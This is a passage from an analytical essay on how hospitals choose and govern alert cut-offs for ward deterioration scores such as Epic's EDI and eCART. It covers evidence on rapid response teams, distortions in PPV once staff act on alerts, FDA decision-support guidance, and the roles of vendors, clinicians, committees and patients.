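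Simpler changes have had effects of a similar size. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* examined the effect of introducing a team, not a prediction model. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied a British hospital that automatically relayed abnormal vital signs from two ward areas to an existing team.

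| Programme | Who received the warning | Comparison | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Before and after, flagged patients | Adjusted odds 18% lower |
| Kaiser Permanente | Central nurses, then response teams | Staggered introduction, flagged patients | Adjusted risk 16% lower |
| Three Korean hospitals | Ward nurses and doctors | Before and after, all ward patients | Adjusted rate 15% lower |
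| CONCERN | Staff on the patient's unit | Randomised units, all patients | 0.95% to 0.55% |
| Automated vital-sign alerts, UK | Rapid response team | Before and after, all patients | 8.1% to 6.5% |
| New rapid response team | No prediction model studied | Before and after, whole hospital | 1.55% to 1.37% |

Introducing a response team was followed by an 11% fall in hospital deaths, or about 18% after adjustment for the earlier trend. If a hospital adds both a team and an alert and sees a similar fall, it cannot credit the fall to the cut-off. These percentages are not directly comparable with a 16% reduction among flagged patients, which saves far fewer lives across a hospital than a 16% reduction among all patients.

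Evidence also suggests that an alert can fail without a suitable response. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, reports that an automated NEWS alert at Duke did not reduce unexpected ICU transfers or deaths and caused significant alarm fatigue among ward nurses. Duke already had a rapid response team, but the team relied on those nurses to call it. The cut-off may have been too low, NEWS may have been too inaccurate, or the alert may have gone to the wrong people. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and a better score would fix only the second problem.

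The choice of cut-off still matters because it decides which patients the team sees and how many. A very low one could overwhelm even a good team. But a cut-off that worked with one response may not suit another. Kaiser's central nurses could discard false alerts before they reached a hospital, so a hospital without such nurses might need a higher cut-off to protect its team. To test the cut-off itself, hospitals would need to keep the team, training and software the same and randomly assign some wards to alerts at 60 and others to alerts at 70.

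### Why a successful alert can look less accurate

Once staff act on an alert, they change the outcomes that analysts use to measure its accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate under usual care, and the alert flags 70 patients, including 25 of those 50.

| What happens after the alert | Flagged, deteriorated | Flagged, did not | Missed | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
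| Staff never see it | 25 | 45 | 25 | 36% | 50% |
| Staff prevent 10 deteriorations | 15 | 55 | 25 | 21% | 38% |
| Staff move 10 stable patients to the ICU as a precaution | 35 | 35 | 25 | 50% | 58% |

The ten prevented deteriorations appear in the records as false alarms, so an analyst who sees only the PPV and sensitivity would prefer the third row, where the alert helped no patients.

The RWJBarnabas results show this effect. The share of flagged patients who die is the cut-off's PPV for death, so the fall from 23.1% to 18.6% that the researchers present as a benefit would appear in a routine accuracy report as a loss of PPV. If a team responded by raising the cut-off, some of the patients the alert had been helping would no longer trigger it. Retraining the model on these records could do similar harm. Patients with those vital signs and blood results usually recover because someone comes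 to see them, but the new model would not account for those visits and would give the next such patients lower scores.

This also makes it harder to transfer a cut-off between hospitals. A hospital that has used the EDI for years may report a lower PPV than one that has just installed it, even if the score ranks their patients equally well. Published validations are easier to compare if researchers report whether staff could see the score and how staff responded when it was high.

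A hospital can partly avoid the problem by tracking the risk of patients below the cut-off. In the example, that risk is 2.7% in all three rows, because the alert never affects these patients' care. If it starts to rise, the hospital is admitting sicker patients or the score is missing more of them. The hospital can't tell from this check whether the alert still works for the patients it flags.

Hiding a random share of alerts, as the Barnes-Jewish trial did, would answer that question. The patients with hidden alerts show how many flagged patients deteriorate under usual care, and comparing them with patients whose alerts are sent shows how many deteriorations the response prevents. However, some patients would go without a warning that might save them. That objection is serious for a patient with an EDI of 85 but much weaker for one near the cut-off, where clinicians are unsure whether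 an alert is worthwhile and patients just below it already receive none.

A hospital that alerts at a score of 60 could leave all alerts above 65 in place and randomise only patients whose scores peak between 55 and 65. If 20% of these patients deteriorate without an alert and the hospital hopes alerts will reduce that to 15%, it would need about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

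## Who has the authority to set and change a cut-off

A cut-off determines which patients get a visit and how much work staff have to do, though changing it may take only minutes in the software. Vendors, regulators, hospital committees, intensivists, ward staff and patients all have some claim to decide where it is set. In the spring of 2020, hospitals had to make that decision within weeks, and they interpreted the same score in conflicting ways.

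### Conflicting readings of the EDI in April 2020

*Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (2020), an article from the health news outlet STAT reposted on a blog by Awesome Capital, described these differences. Parkview Health, a nine-hospital system in Indiana and Ohio, analysed nearly 100 cases and found that 75% of patients who scored between 38 and 55 on the EDI eventually went to the ICU. Its clinicians used that range to help decide which patients needed closer monitoring and which should move from an outlying site to a larger hospital.

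The University of Michigan's team tested the score on about 200 patients and found it useful only near the top and bottom of its scale. Singh told STAT that some patients had mid-range scores for days and then suddenly needed intensive care, while others with similar scores never did. Stanford had seen too few patients to judge whether the score was useful.

A score of 45 made a patient a candidate for extra monitoring at Parkview but carried no label at Michigan. In the later Michigan data, patients who scored 37.9 or higher in the first 48 hours had a risk of about 21%, far below Parkview's 75%. Small numbers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if only 20 Parkview patients had scores in the middle range and 15 of them were transferred to the ICU, the 95% interval would be 53% to 89%.

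The counting method may explain more. Michigan sorted patients by their highest score, while Parkview's 75% may include patients who later had very high scores, since a patient whose score climbs from 30 to 80 probably passes through the range from 38 to 55. The two systems may also have differed in how readily they admitted patients to intensive care.

Mark Pierce, Parkview's chief medical informatics officer, accepted that nobody had enough cases for a statistically valid test. He argued that hospitals should use the numbers they had and "err on the side of patient care", a phrase KFF Health News used as the headline of its summary of the STAT report, *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'*. This harm ratio is defensible in an emergency because it means accepting extra monitoring to avoid missing patients. But when nurses are scarce, monitoring one patient more closely can mean monitoring another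 less.

The STAT article adds to the doubt about whether Michigan's clinicians were blind to the score. It reports that they were already using the research team's thresholds on rounds and in a command centre, so the score may have influenced decisions that affected some of the study's later outcomes. The intensivists' choice had begun to affect care before the first preprint appeared, and STAT does not report who approved using the thresholds.

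### What a vendor knows and what it doesn't

A vendor can compare far more patients than one hospital can. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Can Help Hospitals Triage COVID-19 Patients* reports Epic's statement that six organisations had tested the EDI on about 3,000 COVID-19 patients by the end of March 2020. Epic concluded that the model "performed well and didn't need to be changed". Epic also said 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 such patients. With access to that many results, a vendor could have shown Parkview and Michigan why their findings differed.

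But Epic's conclusion was about the model's overall performance, which doesn't settle where to put a cut-off.

eCART, a ward deterioration score from the company AgileMD, comes with default cut-offs of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. The FDA cleared it in June 2024, and Innolitics reprints the clearance documents. AgileMD tested the score on 1.77 million past hospital stays in three health systems, where it had produced about 133 million scores, or 75 per stay. An outcome counted if the patient died or moved to the ICU within 24 hours of a score.

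The documents give counts for both cut-offs, so readers can calculate the risk for scores from 93 up to 97 and see what a hospital gains by choosing the lower cut-off.

| Patients | Scores flagged at 93 | Sensitivity at 93 | PPV at 93 | Risk from 93 up to 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5% | 52% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| COVID-19 | 16.6% | 70% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| Congestive heart failure | 11.2% | 54% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
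| White | 7.7% | 52% | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| Black | 6.5% | 48% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Asian | 7.2% | 53% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 6.7% | 47% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 7.2% | 56% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The last column supports the vendor's claim to authority. Scores in this range carry a similar risk in most groups, including Black and white patients, even though sensitivity differs by four percentage points between those two groups. The 6.0% figure is based on only 1,427 people. A single hospital could rarely make these comparisons with its own records.

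The second column shows the limit of that claim. The same cut-off flags more than twice as large a share of scores among COVID-19 patients as among all patients, so a team on a COVID-19 ward would have many more alerts to answer. AgileMD cannot know how many nurses that ward has on a given shift to answer them.

The defaults also contain a value judgement. AgileMD scaled eCART by specificity, so roughly 93% of scores in stable patients fall below 93. Lowering the cut-off from 97 to 93 adds about 22 false flags for each correct flag it adds. Many of the false flags are repeat scores for the same patients, so staff might make fewer than 22 unneeded visits, but the hospital still has to decide whether the extra correct flags justify the extra false ones.

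Vendors also have a commercial interest in making their products look useful, and hospitals cannot always check their claims. In Undark's *Amid a Pandemic, a Health Care Algorithm Shows Promise and Peril* (2021), physicians objected that the EDI was gaining popularity without being transparent. Edelson and colleagues found that NEWS, a simple score with a public formula, ranked patients better than the EDI. A hospital that deferred to Epic because the EDI's formula was more complex would therefore have relied on the less accurate score.

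### What the FDA regulates

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
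2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A ward score can plausibly meet the first criterion, because the FDA generally does not treat routine vital signs taken at separate times as a pattern. But the FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Staff may follow wrong advice, or they may fail to act because no alert prompted them, which is a particular danger for patients just below a cut-off.

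The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against, for example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours is a focus of its oversight. Staff confirmed at a public briefing, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the 24-hour version fails the fourth criterion. The guidance also treats software as a device if it predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation.

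By this reasoning, a deterioration alert that summons a rapid response team looks like a device. The EDI is less clear because it predicts events 12 to 38 hours ahead. Epic could argue that this gives a doctor time to review the patient, while a critic could point to the FDA's 24-hour example and the EDI's unpublished weights. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. The guidance is not legally binding.

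A regulator is independent of both the seller and the hospital and can demand evidence that neither would otherwise publish. The rule that covers eCART requires the manufacturer to report sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV as both counts and percentages. Those counts made the calculations in the eCART table possible. Outsiders have no equivalent document for the EDI and have had to rely on individual hospitals' studies.

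However, FDA clearance does not establish that a cut-off is the best one. The agency found eCART "substantially equivalent" to CLEWICU, intensive care software it had cleared earlier. That comparison covers safety and effectiveness for the intended use, not whether a hospital should choose 93 or 97. The FDA also does not staff the team that will answer the alerts.

### Changing the cut-off of a cleared product

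The eCART summary lists 93 and 97 as "default thresholds", which suggests that other settings are possible, but it does not specify who may change them. It leaves the response to hospitals, whose staff follow their own institution's workflows. AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, a public description of the product, also mentions "institution-defined workflows" and customisable pathways but does not mention cut-offs.

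The clearance letter makes the manufacturer responsible for reviewing, approving and documenting changes to the device's design. Some changes also require a new submission to the FDA. A manufacturer can sometimes avoid a new submission with a predetermined change control plan, in which the agency authorises specified changes in advance. *K233253 eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite ("eCART")*, an entry in an unofficial database of FDA records, lists no such plan for eCART.

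None of this shows that a hospital is forbidden to move the cut-off. If the software already lets hospitals choose a value, using that setting may not change the design. But a hospital shouldn't assume this just because the setting exists. It should ask AgileMD in writing which values the cleared labelling covers and what evidence supports each one.

A related clearance shows that the FDA can accept local definitions. In April 2026, the FDA cleared a new version of the Etiometry Platform, which displays data and calculates risk indices in intensive care. The new version added support for an "institution-defined classification of cardiogenic shock", a condition in which the heart pumps too little blood. The hospital supplies the definition, but the manufacturer had to describe the feature to the FDA. Because this is one ICU product and not a ward score, it only hints at how the FDA would treat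 an adjustable alert.

A hospital can also keep the manufacturer's cut-off and change how staff respond to a score. For example, a nurse might review the record at a moderate-risk score of 93, and a doctor might go to the bedside at 97. Changing the response leaves the software as it is, but affects the workload and the number of patients helped almost as much as moving the cut-off would.

### The argument for local clinicians

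Many of these limits point towards the people who treat the patients. Their claim to authority rests on four premises:

1. A good cut-off depends on the risk at each score, the harms of each mistake and the staff available to respond.
2. These differ between hospitals.
3. Local clinicians know them better than a vendor or regulator does.
4. The people who know most about a decision and answer for its results should make it.

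If all four hold, local clinicians should set the cut-off.

The first premise follows from how net benefit and workload are calculated. The second is clearly true of staffing and of how common deterioration is. The eCART figures suggest that risk at a given score may vary less, but the EDI's uneven results show that this shouldn't be assumed.

The third premise is only partly true. An experienced nurse knows how long an assessment takes and what other work would go undone meanwhile. She cannot know from experience whether patients who score 62 have a 15% or a 30% risk, because she sees too few of them and doesn't follow them all to discharge. Estimating that risk requires data that a ward may lack but a vendor or a large health system may have.

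The fourth premise leaves out conflicts of interest. People who know a lot about a decision may also benefit from a particular outcome. "Local clinicians" includes intensivists, ward nurses and response teams, and a change that helps one group can burden another.

### Intensivists who also control the beds

Intensivists know which patients benefit from intensive care and what problems an unneeded transfer causes, which was a good reason to involve them at Michigan. In many hospitals they also decide who gets the last ICU bed, so they have a reason to prefer fewer referrals when the unit is full.

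The conflict can affect the data even if every intensivist acts in good faith. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, and 40 of them move to the ICU when beds are available. The PPV for ICU transfer is 40%. During a shortage, intensivists admit only 25 of 40 equally ill patients, and ward staff manage the other 15. The PPV falls to 25%, and the number needed to evaluate rises from 2.5 to 4.

Anyone who reads the new plot might conclude that the score has become less accurate and so raise the cut-off. Fewer patients would then reach the intensivists, and the shortage would be harder to see in the records. The Michigan study could have this problem because 85% of its outcomes included ICU-level care.

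Intensivists' control over ICU beds doesn't justify excluding them from decisions about the cut-off. A hospital can reduce the effect of bed allocation on the outcome by defining the outcome as a need for specific treatments, such as ventilation or drugs to support blood pressure, instead of a move to the unit. Intensivists can then judge the harms, while someone who doesn't allocate beds approves the cut-off.

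### A hospital with too few events

A small hospital may lack the evidence to choose a cut-off, even if its clinicians are capable and have no conflict of interest. If it has 1,000 stays a year and its results match the earlier general-ward example, a cut-off of 68.8 would flag 62 patients, of whom 16 would deteriorate. The PPV would be 26%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 38%, so after a year the hospital could not tell whether staff were making about three assessments or six for each patient who deteriorates.

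A hospital with few recorded outcomes should use pooled estimates of risk rather than its own, and let its own clinicians judge the harms and workload. It can measure how often the score crosses the alert threshold of 68.8 within a few months, because counting alerts doesn't require outcome data.

Local clinicians know things that pooled data do not contain. Some of Parkview's sites, for example, have no ICU, so a true alert there may lead to an ambulance journey. An unneeded transfer is then a greater burden than it would be in a large hospital, which favors a higher cut-off, but a missed patient is also further from help, which favors a lower one. A distant vendor would struggle to weigh these differences.

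St. Luke's University Health Network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey will face this problem if it customises the EDI for each campus, as it plans to do because illness rates and social conditions vary. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* reports that the network uses the EDI on 16 campuses. A score above 60 alerts a nurse who monitors patients from a remote centre.

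Separate cut-offs for the 16 campuses could correct for real differences in risk, but they would divide the network's data into smaller sets, so some cut-offs might differ by chance. St. Luke's could start with a shared cut-off and change it at a campus only when local data show a clear difference or the local response differs.

### Two hospitals and a score of 62

A patient with an EDI of 62 would trigger an alert at St. Luke's and at RWJBarnabas, but not at Stanford, which used a threshold of 65. Patients with the same score could therefore get different care, and whether this is unfair depends on why the hospitals' thresholds differ.

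St. Luke's sends many alerts to a nurse who can look at a record remotely, so a false alert may take less time there than at Stanford, where the alert prompted a meeting between nurse and physician. The two hospitals could therefore agree on the harms and still choose different cut-offs. Their staffing levels might also differ.

A difference in cut-offs would be harder to defend if one hospital had copied a round number and the other had chosen by eye from a small sample. In 2020, Parkview and Michigan also appeared to disagree about the facts. Shared definitions and pooled records could have settled much of that disagreement.

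Hospitals with local authority can therefore set different cut-offs, but each should be able to explain its own. If two hospitals agree on the risk at a score of 62 and on how well their responses work, any remaining difference between their cut-offs must come from their resources or values. A patient or manager can then question those.

St. Luke's reports 34% fewer cardiac arrests between 2022 and 2024, and a rise in survival after an arrest from 24% to 36%. The network's own figures, which have no comparison group, are a reason to study its programme, but they can't show that 60 is a better cut-off than 65.

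### The people who answer the alerts

Ward nurses and response teams can tell whether an alert gives them new information and whether they have time to act on it. The Inquirer describes a nurse at St. Luke's who had noticed a patient's raised heart rate but had not yet opened the chart when a critical care doctor, whose team had received the alert first, arrived. The nurse found the tool reassuring, but a less well-run system could bring people to the bedside before the patient's own nurse knows why.

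Staff who answer alerts see more of a system's false alarms than of the deteriorations it misses. At eCART's cut-off of 93, there are about ten false flags for each correct one, and staff notice the work these create. Yet nearly half the scores before a deterioration fall below the cut-off and produce no alert. A nurse who sees only the alerts may reasonably ask for a higher cut-off without realising how many patients the current one misses.

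The response team should be able to demand a review of the cut-off but not to raise it alone. It should also receive a regular list of patients who deteriorated without an alert. If the team says it can't safely answer the current number of alerts, managers should have to add staff, simplify the response or approve a higher cut-off. Leaving the alerts on without making any of these changes puts the risk on nurses who had no say in the choice.

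### A committee with a named owner

A committee can bring these groups together and check the vendor's evidence. Johns Hopkins, RWJBarnabas and SickKids all used such committees, which make it harder for an intensivist, a manager or a vendor to decide alone.

Committees can also be slow, and each member may assume that someone else is watching the alert. A committee may have many tools to oversee, and if it spends its time approving new models, it may never recheck the old ones. Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that more than 100 hospitals were using the EDI, and that many also built models to decide whom to test first or to monitor at home.

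In 2020, some hospitals compressed a validation process that often takes months or years into a couple of weeks, according to STAT. Speed mattered because a committee that insisted on its usual timetable would have left clinicians to use the score informally, as some at Michigan may have done.

It would be better to make one named person responsible for the cut-off and give them limited power to change it in an emergency. The head of the response team, for example, could change it immediately during a surge, but the change would expire after four weeks unless the committee renewed it. They would have to record the reason the same day. This would let staff act quickly while preventing temporary changes from becoming permanent just because nobody remembered to reverse them.

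### Should patients set their own cut-offs?

A hospital committee still makes one choice for many people. In a *Nature Medicine* commentary described by Stanford HAI, the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue that medical AI should take account of each patient's values. Their main example is breast cancer screening, where a false positive can lead to an unneeded biopsy and a false negative can mean a missed cancer.

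One argument for involving patients is that they differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed cases, and they live with the results. If a programmer builds in one threshold for everyone, the software ignores those differences and may hide the uncertainty from patients. On this view, developers should show the probability to the clinician and patient, or adjust the recommendation to the patient's values.

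Creel and her co-authors suggest a questionnaire like those financial advisers use to measure an investor's tolerance for risk. Patients could override their earlier answers, and a default would apply to those with no clear preference. The authors acknowledge that wording can influence the answers and that many patients will need the risks explained first.

The argument is persuasive for screening, where there is time to talk and the patient bears most of both harms. A ward alert is different because the EDI can change every 15 minutes and a deteriorating patient may be confused or unconscious. Hospitals could ask about preferences at admission, but few people could say in advance how many unneeded nurse visits they would accept.

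The larger difficulty is that patients share the response team. A false alert does the flagged patient little harm, so most patients would have good reason to ask for a low cut-off. If a team with time for one more visit honors an anxious patient's choice of a 5% cut-off, that patient, whose risk is 8%, could get the visit instead of someone with a 20% risk who expressed no preference.

Patients' values should have more influence over what happens after the alert than over the cut-off itself. A patient may refuse ventilation or want comfort care. RWJBarnabas already withholds red alerts for patients receiving comfort care, which respects a decision about treatment without giving everyone a personal cut-off.

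Patients also have a stronger claim to a say at the low-risk end, because they bear the extra risk of moving to lower-acuity care. One patient might accept a 5% risk of deterioration in order to go home, while another might refuse a 1% risk. The hospital can set an upper limit on risk for everyone, but below it the clinician should explain the risk and give weight to the patient's preference. That preference cannot always be decisive during a surge, when a patient who stays may keep a sicker one out of a bed.

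For shared cut-offs, patients could have seats on the committee. They might ask why the hospital accepts four unneeded assessments to find one deteriorating patient, rather than eight. *Nature Medicine*'s screening example gives no method for combining such views. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to publish how a model behaves in test cases that involve value judgements, and whose choices its own resemble. A model's choices might match most insurers' preferences but not most patients'. For an alert, the accepted number of unneeded assessments would be a simpler label, and a hospital could publish it now.

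### What a decision record should hold

Vendors and pooled studies are the better source for the risk at each score, but local staff know more about workload and the likely effects of a response. Regulators can require evidence about the product, and patients can challenge the weight a hospital gives to each harm. A written record would show who supplied each part of the decision. The following example uses the earlier group of 1,000 invented patients, with illustrative deadlines and triggers.

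| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the rapid response team, with a named deputy; the committee approves permanent changes |
| Cut-off and software version | Score of 60 or more, with the model's version number |
| Planned response | A response nurse reviews the record within 15 minutes and visits if needed |
| Exemptions | Patients already receiving ICU-level care or comfort care |
| Evidence | 100 patients flagged, of whom 46 deteriorated; 46 of the 900 unflagged patients also deteriorated (5.1%) |
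| Value judgement | Clinicians accept up to four unneeded assessments for each extra patient found |
| Rejected: 70 | 50 fewer alerts, but 15 more deteriorating patients missed |
| Rejected: 50 | 14 more patients found, but about six unneeded assessments for each |
| Disagreements | The response team preferred 70 because of night staffing |
| Review date | Six months after the alert starts |
| Triggers for an earlier review | Alerts over budget for two weeks, risk among unflagged patients above 7%, or a change in software, patients or response |

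Recording the rejected options is as useful as recording the chosen one. If the hospital later hires more night staff, the committee can see that the main objection to a cut-off of 60 no longer applies.

The triggers don't include positive predictive value (PPV), because it falls when staff prevent deterioration. In a group of 900 unflagged patients, chance alone would rarely raise the risk from 5.1% to 7%. A single unexpected death should prompt a case review, but changing the cut-off immediately could flood the team with alerts because of one unusual patient.

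A new version of a model can give the same patient a different score, so a cut-off of 60 may represent a higher or lower risk after a software update. A hospital should ask the vendor for notice before each update and run the old and new versions side by side on live data. If 100 patients reach 60 under the old version and 140 do under the new one, the cut-off's owner should find out why before staff receive the extra alerts.
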